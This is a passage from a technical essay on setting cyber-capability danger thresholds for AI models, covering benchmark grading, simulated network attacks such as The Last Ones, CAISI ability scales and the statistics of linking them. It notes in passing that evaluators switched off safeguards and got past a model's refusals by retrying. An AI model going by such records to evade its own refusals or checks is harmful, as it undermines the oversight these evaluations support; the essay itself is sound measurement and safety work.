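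Readers usually can't correct for such differences, because researchers rarely report them. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one report mentioned a time limit. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites a broader review by Wei and colleagues (2025), who concluded that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues recommend a checklist for future studies. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they could use.

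The reversed order of experts and average people comes from missing scores, so better reporting would not fix it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the models, under the same conditions. This would supply the missing results for average people on hard benchmarks, but researchers would also need to test experts on the easy ones. Testing even a few dozen people from each group on the same mix of easy and hard tasks would probably improve the human scale more than refitting the existing scores again.

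A commenter on the first study rejected its labels. The commenter argued that if models had really passed average people, generalists and experts, those people would no longer be employable, and they still are. The commenter thought the study showed only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which was already obvious from METR's work. Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that matching experts on a benchmark does not mean replacing them at work. She said the comparison was still real, because actual experts had taken these tests in limited time and done worse than the leading models.

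Employment is a poor test of the lab's claim, since jobs involve ambiguity, other people and months of continuous work, which benchmarks leave out. But the commenter has a point about the labels, because someone who reads "domain expert level" in a safety policy will think of the job. The reply also overstates how many experts took the tests. The domain experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate from the MMLU paper, so GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark in that group's row that experts took. A more accurate name for the point at 2.54 would be "level with PhD scientists on graduate science questions".

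## Hacking tests: graded challenges and a 32-step simulated attack

A computer can usually mark a hacking test by checking whether the model retrieved a hidden string, whereas a biology test needs an answer key that specialists may dispute. The bigger problem is that hacking tests vary widely in difficulty, from beginners' exercises to simulated attacks on a whole company.

### From grades to a capability level

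Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, proposed a method in 2025 for assigning a model a capability level, which it describes in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Specialists sort hacking challenges into grades of difficulty. The model attempts each challenge several times, and the evaluators plot its success rate in each grade. The curve usually falls from near 100% in the easiest grade to near zero in the hardest. The model's capability level is the grade at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10%.

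This is the threshold calculation turned around: Irregular fixes the model and looks for the difficulty that gives the required success rate. For a model with ability θ and tasks with slope a, that difficulty is

b* = θ − ln(p*/(1 − p*))/a

At a preset rate of 50%, the level equals the model's ability. At 10%, it is 2.20 logits higher if the slope is 1. A lower preset rate is therefore more cautious, because it gives the same model a higher level.

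Irregular translates skill levels into risks by listing, for each kind of attack, the combinations of skills that would be enough to carry it out, with a minimum level for each skill. A model poses the risk if it meets every minimum in at least one combination. A model that can only write deceptive emails, however well, is therefore far from being able to attack a large company by itself.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Irregular's grades to test Beam, a model released in November whose parameters anyone can download. Beam worked alone on 50 unpublished challenges and could issue up to 1,000 commands on each:

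| Grade | Challenges | Solved by Beam | Solved by the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | All or nearly all, for most models |
| Medium | 21 | About half | About half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | At most 5 (second-highest number) | 1 to 6 |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | 1, by a single model |

If Beam solved at least two of the hard challenges, its success rate on them was above 10%, and its level is between hard and expert. Reflection AI did not calculate a level, but it rated Beam's hacking risk as Limited, partly because comparable open models were about as capable. Nobody can convert that rating into a threshold point, because the standard changes whenever another developer releases a better open model.

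Beam did worse than most models on the easy challenges and better than most on the hard ones, which shouldn't happen if all the challenges measure one ability with equal slopes. This may be chance, since with 9 successes in 14, a 95% interval for Beam's true success rate on easy challenges runs from 35% to 87%. Or the grades may not match what models find difficult. Reflection AI adds that it ran Beam in general-purpose software not tuned for security work, and that better software could raise the scores considerably.

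### What one expert challenge can settle

The expert challenge is private, so a model that solves it is unlikely to have memorised a solution. Retrieving the string proves that the model can do at least one task that specialists consider expert work. The challenge also separates the one model that solved it from all the others.

A failure is much weaker evidence. A model that could solve 90% of expert challenges would still fail a randomly chosen one 10% of the time. Repeating the same challenge would measure the model's success rate on it precisely but give hardly any information about the rest of the grade. Evaluators would need to see a model fail all of 29 different expert challenges to conclude with 95% confidence that it solves fewer than 10% of them. Beam's results therefore set a lower limit on its level but practically no upper limit.

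Larger test suites also have few expert tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), only eight of them expert grade. A model that failed all eight could still have a true success rate of up to 31% on such tasks. AISI defines an apprentice task as one that calls for roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, a practitioner task three to ten, and an expert task more than ten. These grades are easier to interpret than "hard", but they aren't a human baseline because they don't give the success rate of people with that experience.

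Grades also rank challenges by difficulty without measuring how far apart they are. The gap between hard and expert could be half a logit or five, so even with an accurate success rate in every grade, a developer could not work out how much more ability Beam needs.

### Rated and estimated difficulty

Calibration supplies the missing distances. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 250 software-defense tasks. In each task, the model gets a real open-source program with planted security flaws and isn't told what or where they are. It has an hour to find and repair them, and it passes if the known attacks fail and the program still works. Each model attempted every task four times.

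They then fitted a one-parameter success curve to the results. On the task of median difficulty, the expected success rate is 77% for the four strongest models (1.21 logits above the task), 61% for the next two (0.45 above), and 42% for the other five (0.32 below). If a policy required 80% success on this task, the threshold would be 1.39 logits above it, which is 0.18 logits above the strongest group.

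The fit puts 66 of the 250 tasks above the ability of the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the model should solve each of them less than half the time. The 95% interval runs from 48 to 78 tasks. Grades assigned by experts don't come with such an interval, so readers can't tell how far to trust the boundary between "hard" and "expert".

Calibration can't place the 20 tasks that no model solved in any attempt, but specialists can still rank them. It would make sense to use expert grades for such tasks until some models solve them, then switch to calibrated estimates.

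The scale also averages over different skills. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sorted the flaws into ten classes, and each of the four strongest models led in at least one class. These difficulties also don't measure how well a model can attack, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. The US government's hacking scale, which also covers attack tasks, is closer to what is needed to set a danger threshold.

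### The Last Ones

Short challenges don't test whether a model can string many actions together. In Irregular's own tests, Beam's average success rate on individual tasks was 43% to 60%, depending on the category, but it completed none of the long scenarios. This could happen even if Beam isn't bad at planning, because a model with a 50% chance of completing each of five stages would complete all five only 3% of the time. In ten such scenarios, it would most likely complete none.

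AISI's best-known long test is The Last Ones, the simulated attack on which Anterola and colleagues base their hacking threshold. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to pass 32 steps to reach protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and for the leading American models of July 2026. Anterola and colleagues list earlier models. All had a budget of 100 million tokens per run:

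| Model | Average steps | Full completions | Completion rate predicted from average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

The last column assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent of one another, which the results themselves can test.

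The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anterola and colleagues list with an average of 22 steps and 6 completions in 10 runs. These figures are very unlikely to come from the same runs, because six full completions would account for 192 of the 220 steps and leave the other four runs with an average of seven, well below Claude Opus 4.5's result. An earlier AISI report gave 3 completions in 10, and AISI obtained the 6 in 10 with a newer version of the model, so the average of 22 probably comes from the older version.

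### The threshold point of a chain

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous once it completes the whole attack half the time. If the 32 steps are equally difficult and independent, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of passing one step, q, multiplied by itself 32 times:

q³² = 0.5, so q = 0.5^(1/32) = 97.9%

The odds at 97.9% are about 46 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 3.82. With a slope of 1, the threshold point is therefore 3.82 logits above the difficulty of a single step. A model whose ability equals the step difficulty would pass each step half the time and complete the attack about once in four billion runs.

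| Required completion rate | Required success per step | Logits above step difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 91.9% | 2.43 |
| 20% | 95.1% | 2.96 |
| 50% | 97.9% | 3.82 |
| 80% | 99.3% | 4.96 |

A chain behaves like a single steep task. Here, going from 20% to 80% completion takes 2.0 logits of ability, compared with 2.77 on an ordinary task with a slope of 1. Small improvements at each step can therefore turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does, which may partly explain why completions rose from zero to 7 in 10 within about five months.

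### Whether the steps are equal and independent

We can check the calculation against the average number of steps passed. If a model passes each step with probability q and stops at its first failure, it passes q + q² + … + q³² steps on average. Setting this sum equal to the observed average gives q, and the table of results lists q³² as the predicted completion rate.

Every model completed the attack less often than predicted. Across the 75 runs in the table, the assumption predicts about 27 completions, but there were 16. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

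The most natural explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.3 Codex and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 all averaged about 11 steps. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Models can therefore complete many manageable steps and then reach one that stops most of them. AISI cautions that it can't tell from a stall whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

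One hard step can largely determine the threshold. If 31 steps have difficulty 0 and one has difficulty 5, a 50% completion rate requires an ability of 5.33, compared with 3.82 if all 32 steps have difficulty 0. Evaluators would do better to measure that one step carefully than to average over all 32.

Dependence between steps can lower the threshold instead. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path, and a model that has understood one part of the network may pass several checkpoints almost automatically. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If each milestone is effectively a single task and all nine are equally hard, a model needs a 92.6% chance of passing each one to have a 50% chance of completing the attack. This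 puts the threshold only 2.52 logits above the difficulty of one milestone.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the steps' probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence if each one refers to runs that have already passed the earlier steps. AISI could therefore count how many runs reach each step and how many get past it, then estimate 32 separate difficulties. The final steps would have the least data, since a model that completes 2 runs in 10 may reach them only a few times.

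Multiplying the stages' probabilities is less reliable when those probabilities come from elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues used experts' estimates to build an illustrative chain for a ransomware attack, with an overall success rate of about 8%. They treat that rate as a placeholder, and it moved between about 5% and 12% when the probabilities changed for the two stages that most hinder models in The Last Ones.

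### Any full completion as a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for all developers that counts only full completions of the attack, which avoids modelling the steps. It is the lowest of several floors, and the higher ones cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems. They argue that "any completion" is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. They also argue that it marks a real change, because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

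The rule still implies a required success rate, which is 6.7% for an even chance of passing in ten attempts. That figure comes from setting the chance of at least one success to one half, where p is the success rate per attempt:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

If the simulated attack is modeled as a chain of 32 equally difficult steps, a model with a 6.7% chance of completing it on each independent attempt has a 50% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. Setting the threshold there puts it 2.43 logits above the difficulty of a step, which is 1.39 logits lower than requiring a 50% chance of completion on a single attempt. If the model gets a hundred attempts instead of ten, the threshold falls to 1.78 logits above the step difficulty.

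With only ten attempts, luck can also affect whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with a true completion rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing it, while one with a true rate of 20% has an 11% chance of staying below it.

Anterola and colleagues try to guard against a single lucky run by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they specify, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, which puts the lower end at about 0.3%, so the model crosses the threshold.

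A stricter version could require the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes at least three completions in ten runs. Kimi K3 would fall short. The result for GPT-5.5 would depend on who ran the test, since OpenAI reported 2 completions in 10 and AISI reported 3. A developer who wants a threshold at 5% or 10% needs many more than ten runs.

The computing budget matters as much as the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion.

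The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for fresh runs of one simulation but not for attacks on different targets. On CWE-bench, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 67.1% of single attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would solve 98.8% of them within four attempts. It actually solves 79.2%, because the failures are concentrated in tasks that it rarely or never solves.

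The same would apply to an attacker who chooses one network and tries ten times. Suppose the success rate averages 6.7% over all networks, but the model has no chance against half of them and a 13.4% chance per attempt against the other half. The attacker would then have a 38% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for an attacker who tries ten different networks once each. A threshold based on repeated attempts therefore better describes criminals who will accept any victim than criminals who have a particular one in mind.

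Completing The Last Ones is also limited evidence of danger, because the simulation has no human defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a planted route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if given access and told to. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so completing the simulation doesn't show that a model has reached that level.

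AISI has since built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true completion rate above about 74% with 95% confidence. None of the three models had a mixture of successes and failures, so these results show only that the difficulty of Zero Energy lies somewhere between the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and that of GPT-6 Astra.

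## The US government's separate scales for hacking and general ability

To place a test like Zero Energy more precisely, evaluators need many models and tasks on one scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, has built two such scales, one for general ability and one for hacking. Because most models have a general score, a developer might want to express a hacking threshold on the general scale, but someone would first have to link the two scales.

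### Points and odds

In its evaluation of the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter success curve to individual tasks:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here δ is the task's difficulty, and every slope is 1. The fit used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so hacking counts for a fifth of a model's general ability.

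CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. If the curve is right, it also has the advantage that a comparison between two models doesn't depend on which tasks they were tested on. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls this test-free measurement.

CAISI reports ability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten, so one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. In these units, the conversion formula becomes

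threshold point = difficulty + 400 × log₁₀(p*/(1 − p*))

At a required success rate of 80%, the odds are 4 and their base-10 logarithm is 0.602, so the threshold is 241 points above the task's difficulty. At 95%, the threshold is 512 points above it.

The table gives CAISI's estimates for four models, their expected success on a hypothetical task with a difficulty of 1,000, and their scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges:

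| Model | General ability (95% interval) | Expected success on a task at 1,000 | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 82% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 50% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 19% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If the threshold were an 80% chance of solving the hypothetical task, it would be at 1,241 points. GPT-5.5 is 19 points above that, but its interval runs from 1,232 to 1,288, so it might not have reached the threshold. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for a real task, because CAISI publishes points for models but not for tasks.

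The choice of benchmarks can matter more than these intervals. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6. On CAISI's suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which includes unpublished tests, V4 scored 199 points lower. A limit at 900 points would have applied to V4 on DeepSeek's choice of tests but not on CAISI's.

The 241 points also depend on the assumption that all slopes are equal, and would double if the true slope were 0.5. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eight benchmarks of refusals, truthfulness and similar behaviour, and rejected it on all eight. Slopes varied about tenfold within each benchmark. They may vary less among hacking tasks, but someone would have to check this before relying on the 241 points for any single task.

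### Two fits and two zeros

By July 2026, CAISI was fitting hacking ability separately from general ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places this open Chinese model level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

The hacking scale uses four benchmarks: CTF-Archive, the older tests Cybench and CVE-Bench, and ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The general scale uses 15 benchmarks. The report describes 15 in total, these four plus the tests of software, science and mathematics, so hacking results apparently count towards both scales. The two scales still rank GLM-5.2 differently relative to other models.

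A two-month difference is small, and CAISI only calls the models "similar". But other results suggest that GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than you would expect from its general ability. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, it scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60% in May. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every difficulty level.

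Suppose a government decided that a model with Opus 4.6's hacking ability needs extra safeguards, and set the limit at 999 points of general ability. If GLM-5.2 is generally weaker than Opus 4.6, as these results suggest, it would fall below the limit even though it has the same hacking ability.

A score on one scale can't be used on the other, because each fit sets its own zero. A model with 1,000 points on the hacking scale need not have 1,000 on the general scale. On both scales, a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of success, but on different tasks, so a new generation of models might gain 100 points in general ability and 150 in hacking. Differences in slope also affect the unit. The one-parameter version sets every slope to 1, so when tasks separate models sharply, it can only represent this by spreading the models' abilities further apart.

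### Estimating a link

The usual way to link two scales is to find models that have a value on both and fit a straight line:

θ_hacking = Aθ_general + B

A is the number of hacking points that go with one point of general ability, and B corrects for the different zeros. The following example uses five invented models:

| Invented model | General ability | Hacking ability | Hacking ability predicted by the line |
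|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 | 490 | 460 |
| Q | 800 | 640 | 720 |
| R | 900 | 870 | 850 |
| S | 1,000 | 1,020 | 980 |
| T | 1,200 | 1,230 | 1,240 |

The line that minimises the squared errors has A = 1.3 and B = −320. Now take an invented hacking task with a difficulty of 1,000 on the hacking scale and a required success rate of 80%. Its threshold point is 1,241 on the hacking scale. To find the matching general ability, subtract B and divide by A:

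(1,241 + 320)/1.3 = 1,201

A developer who applied the hacking limit of 1,241 to the general scale without converting it would set the limit 40 points too high. A model with a general ability of 1,220 would then pass as safe, although the line predicts a hacking ability of 1,266, which is above the hacking limit.

Hacking and general ability are related but different, so the line only gives a prediction of one from the other. If both scales measured the same ability, the line would work like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and any scatter around it would be measurement error. The invented models' hacking abilities are typically about 56 points from the line (the residual standard error). For a new model with a general ability of 1,201, the 95% prediction interval for hacking ability is 1,241 ± 229, which corresponds to a success rate on the task of between 52% and 94%.

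Even with an unlimited number of shared models, the interval would shrink only to about ±110, or success rates from 68% to 88%, if the scatter stayed the same. More data on other models can't remove the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from differences in hacking skill between models with the same general ability.

### Joint fits and fixed difficulties

Two alternatives avoid estimating A and B. One is a joint fit, in which the analyst puts the hacking and general tasks in one table and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. CAISI did this in May, and Epoch AI does something similar with whole benchmarks. Every task then has a difficulty on the same scale, so the conversion formula gives a threshold point directly.

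A single scale gives each model only one ability value, so good hacking results raise a model's general value, while weak results elsewhere hide part of its hacking skill. Any new result can also change every number on the scale, including a limit that a government has written into a rule.

The other option is to keep the general tasks' difficulties at their existing values. The analyst estimates each model's ability from the general tasks alone, then finds the hacking difficulties that best explain the hacking results. A model that hacks unusually well shows up as a poor fit instead of shifting the scale. But errors in the ability estimates carry over into every hacking difficulty, and the hacking results can't correct them.

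The table of CAISI's estimates allows a rough trial of this method. If all the challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond were equally hard and hacking skill followed general ability, every model's score would give the same estimate of their difficulty. But GPT-5.5's 71% gives 1,104, Opus 4.6's 46% gives 1,027, DeepSeek V4's 32% gives 931, and GPT-5.4 mini's 32% gives 880. Requiring an 80% score adds 241 points, which puts the threshold anywhere from 1,121 to 1,345. The low end can't be right, because GPT-5.5, whose general ability is estimated at 1,260, scored only 71%.

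Much of this spread probably arises because the benchmark mixes easy and hard challenges, which flattens its overall curve. CAISI has the result for each challenge, so it could separate this effect from real differences in hacking skill. (One of the four scores is also weak evidence. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the challenges and used its fitted curves to fill in the rest.)

For a hacking threshold, fixed difficulties seem better than a joint fit because they keep the threshold stable and reveal models with unusual hacking ability. A separate hacking scale is better still for models that have taken hacking tests. The link between the hacking and general ability scales is then needed only for models that haven't.

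### Too few models, too close together

School tests typically have thousands of test-takers, but CAISI's general fit has 35. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were designed for human testing, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions. The models' abilities also tend to be skewed or clustered.

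Clustering is a particular problem for a link. If the analyst in the invented example had only models Q, R and S, whose general abilities are within 200 points of each other, A would be 1.9 instead of 1.3, and the threshold on the general scale would drop from 1,201 to 1,109. Developers usually want a link for the newest models, which require the most extrapolation from a line fitted to older models.

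Slopes are also hard to estimate from few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and tracked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in the first half. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, these questions kept only 28% of their steepness in the second half. The figure rose to 68% after they added prior assumptions that discourage extreme values. They had up to 192 models, more than five times as many as CAISI.

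### Tasks nobody has solved

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking scenarios. When every model fails a task, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite without further assumptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped the questions on which all models gave the same result, but a government can't drop a task if its threshold depends on it.

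A Bayesian fit gives an unsolved task a finite difficulty, but that number comes largely from the prior, the analyst's assumption about how difficulties are distributed. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 logits fails a task ten times. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the most probable difficulty is 1.63 logits. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.28. These estimates are about 285 points apart on CAISI's scale, even though both are based on the same ten failures.

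A link between the two scales can't fix this, because it converts a task's position on the hacking scale, and this task doesn't yet have a reliable position. It would be more honest to state such a threshold as a lower limit.

### Budgets, prompts and refusals

Test conditions can shift a model's position on the ability scale by as much as a real difference in skill. CAISI tests GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems using a special answer-formatting instruction from the model's developer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of these tests, and a drop of five percentage points from there corresponds to a drop of about 215 points on the ability scale, because scores near 100% change little even when ability changes a lot.

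Test conditions also differ between evaluators. CAISI allows 1 million tokens on its capture-the-flag challenges, counting input tokens at a reduced rate, while AISI allows 2.5 million per attempt on its short tasks and gives models five attempts. A difficulty estimated under one set of rules may not hold under the other. When AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, it found the same matches, but ability values may still shift with the budget.

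Even one evaluator's results on one benchmark can vary. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, and two weeks later UK AISI and CAISI listed it at 24%. Neither report explains the change. It equals about 26 points of ability, roughly the published margin of error for GPT-5.5.

Refusals are especially damaging to a link because they lower hacking scores but not mathematics scores. A model that could solve 80% of a set of equally hard tasks but refused a quarter of the set would score 60% and appear 170 points weaker than it is. CAISI therefore tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the models could still refuse if their developers had trained them to. When DeepSeek V4 refused some of AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), the evaluators got past the refusals by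 retrying a few times.

### Kimi K3: a position from one benchmark

UK AISI and CAISI had limited access to Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI released the model's weights, so they could run only a few tests. They estimated its position on the hacking scale from ExploitBench alone. Its confidence interval is wider than the other models' because they estimated those models' positions from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

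ExploitBench awards partial credit for stages of an attack, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. With a slope of 1, the gap is 1.9 logits, or about 330 points.

The gap looks larger if only the last stage counts. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. A model that fails all 41 could still have a true success rate of up to 7%, which would put it at least 2.5 logits below the strongest models. Kimi K3's distance from a threshold would therefore depend on whether the threshold was set for complete attacks or for the overall score, even though both use the same benchmark.

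A wider interval reflects the small number of tasks, but not the possibility that exploiting a browser component is a different skill from other hacking. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41% (0.67 logits) but lost to it on the capture-the-flag challenges by 66% to 71% (0.23 logits), so the gap between the two models changes by about 155 points depending on the benchmark. Kimi K3's position could be off by a similar amount in either direction, which is a good reason to treat it as provisional. The estimate doesn't include Kimi K3's one complete run of The Last Ones, which is a useful second piece of evidence.

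### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a model trained on less hacking

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes close to the best closed models on programming. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot kept the general coding tasks but removed hacking data from both the text the model learned from and its reinforcement learning, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

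Moonshot measured the effect with a private test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Logit | Points relative to the released model |
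|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5% | 2.25 | +140 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 1.79 | +59 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 1.45 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 | −373 |

On these figures, and assuming a slope of 1, removing the data lowered the model's hacking ability by 0.8 logits, only about a quarter of the gain since Kimi K3. The size of the drop also depends on the model having three attempts at each task. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rates for a single attempt would be 54% and 43%, and the difference would shrink to 0.5 logits.

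General ability probably changed much less, since Moonshot kept the coding tasks, though it published no general scores for the version with the hacking data. If so, a link between the general and hacking scales would predict the same hacking ability for both versions. No threshold on the general scale could then separate them, although a threshold at 85% on Moonshot's test would.

The evidence for the 0.8-logit difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is weak. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (the numerators are 19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test may have only 21 tasks. If so, the versions differ by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement over Kimi K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to dismiss as chance. An independent test of both versions on a few hundred tasks would show how much the removal achieved, but Moonshot would have to provide the unreleased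 version.

Estimating a model's hacking ability from its general score gives too high a result if the model was trained on less hacking material than usual, and the developer may then take unnecessary precautions. The estimate understates the danger if the model was trained on more. A general score therefore can't replace a hacking test when a model is anywhere near the threshold.

Moonshot used a standard relative to other models instead of choosing a threshold point. It said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model, but it would have scored above it without the removals. This standard changes as other models improve, like the one behind Reflection AI's rating of Beam.

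### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues propose placing tasks on a scale without using other models' results. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and attention. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three example tasks per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels five people agreed on.

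To measure an ability, researchers select tasks that demand no other ability at a higher level, plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the selected tasks correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest tasks would bring that average below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3.

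A rubric could solve two of the problems with linking. It gives hacking and general tasks the same origin and unit from the start, and it can be used to rate a task that no model has solved yet. A developer could set a threshold at, say, level 5 in some kind of knowledge and see how close current models are. The ratings also carry over to new benchmarks, and they predicted models' results on unfamiliar tasks better than methods that used only the task's text.

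However, the existing rubrics are not ready for this use. None covers hacking specifically, and computer science shares a rubric with mathematics, logic and statistics. A model like K3.1 Pro could rate highly in that whole field and still lack knowledge of particular attacks. The tasks are also text-only questions, so the predictions have not been shown to work for attacks that take hundreds of actions. The top category combines everything at level 5 or above, so many threshold tasks might end up in it.

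Zhou and colleagues designed the method so that others can add rubrics and higher levels. Security specialists could write a rubric for hacking and use it to rate tasks that current models already attempt. If the ratings matched the difficulties that CAISI estimates from results, that would be some reason to trust the ratings for unsolved tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no ground truth, so even good agreement among raters wouldn't show that the ratings are correct.

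### Checking for a common factor

Before linking two scales, an analyst can check whether their tests measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, estimated each model's ability separately on each of the eight safety benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together.

One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers labelled the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that scored better on some benchmarks tended to score worse on others, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging these tendencies into a single safety score would hide both.

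None of the eight benchmarks measures hacking or any other dangerous skill, so the result doesn't show whether hacking shares a factor with general ability. CAISI could run the same analysis on its own data. If one factor explained nearly all the variation across its hacking and general tests, a link between the two scales would be close to a true conversion. If hacking formed a second factor, the link would only be a prediction, and the size of that factor would indicate how wide the prediction's interval should be. The answer might not last, because companies keep changing how they train models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution in their forum post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that future models will need a new calibration.

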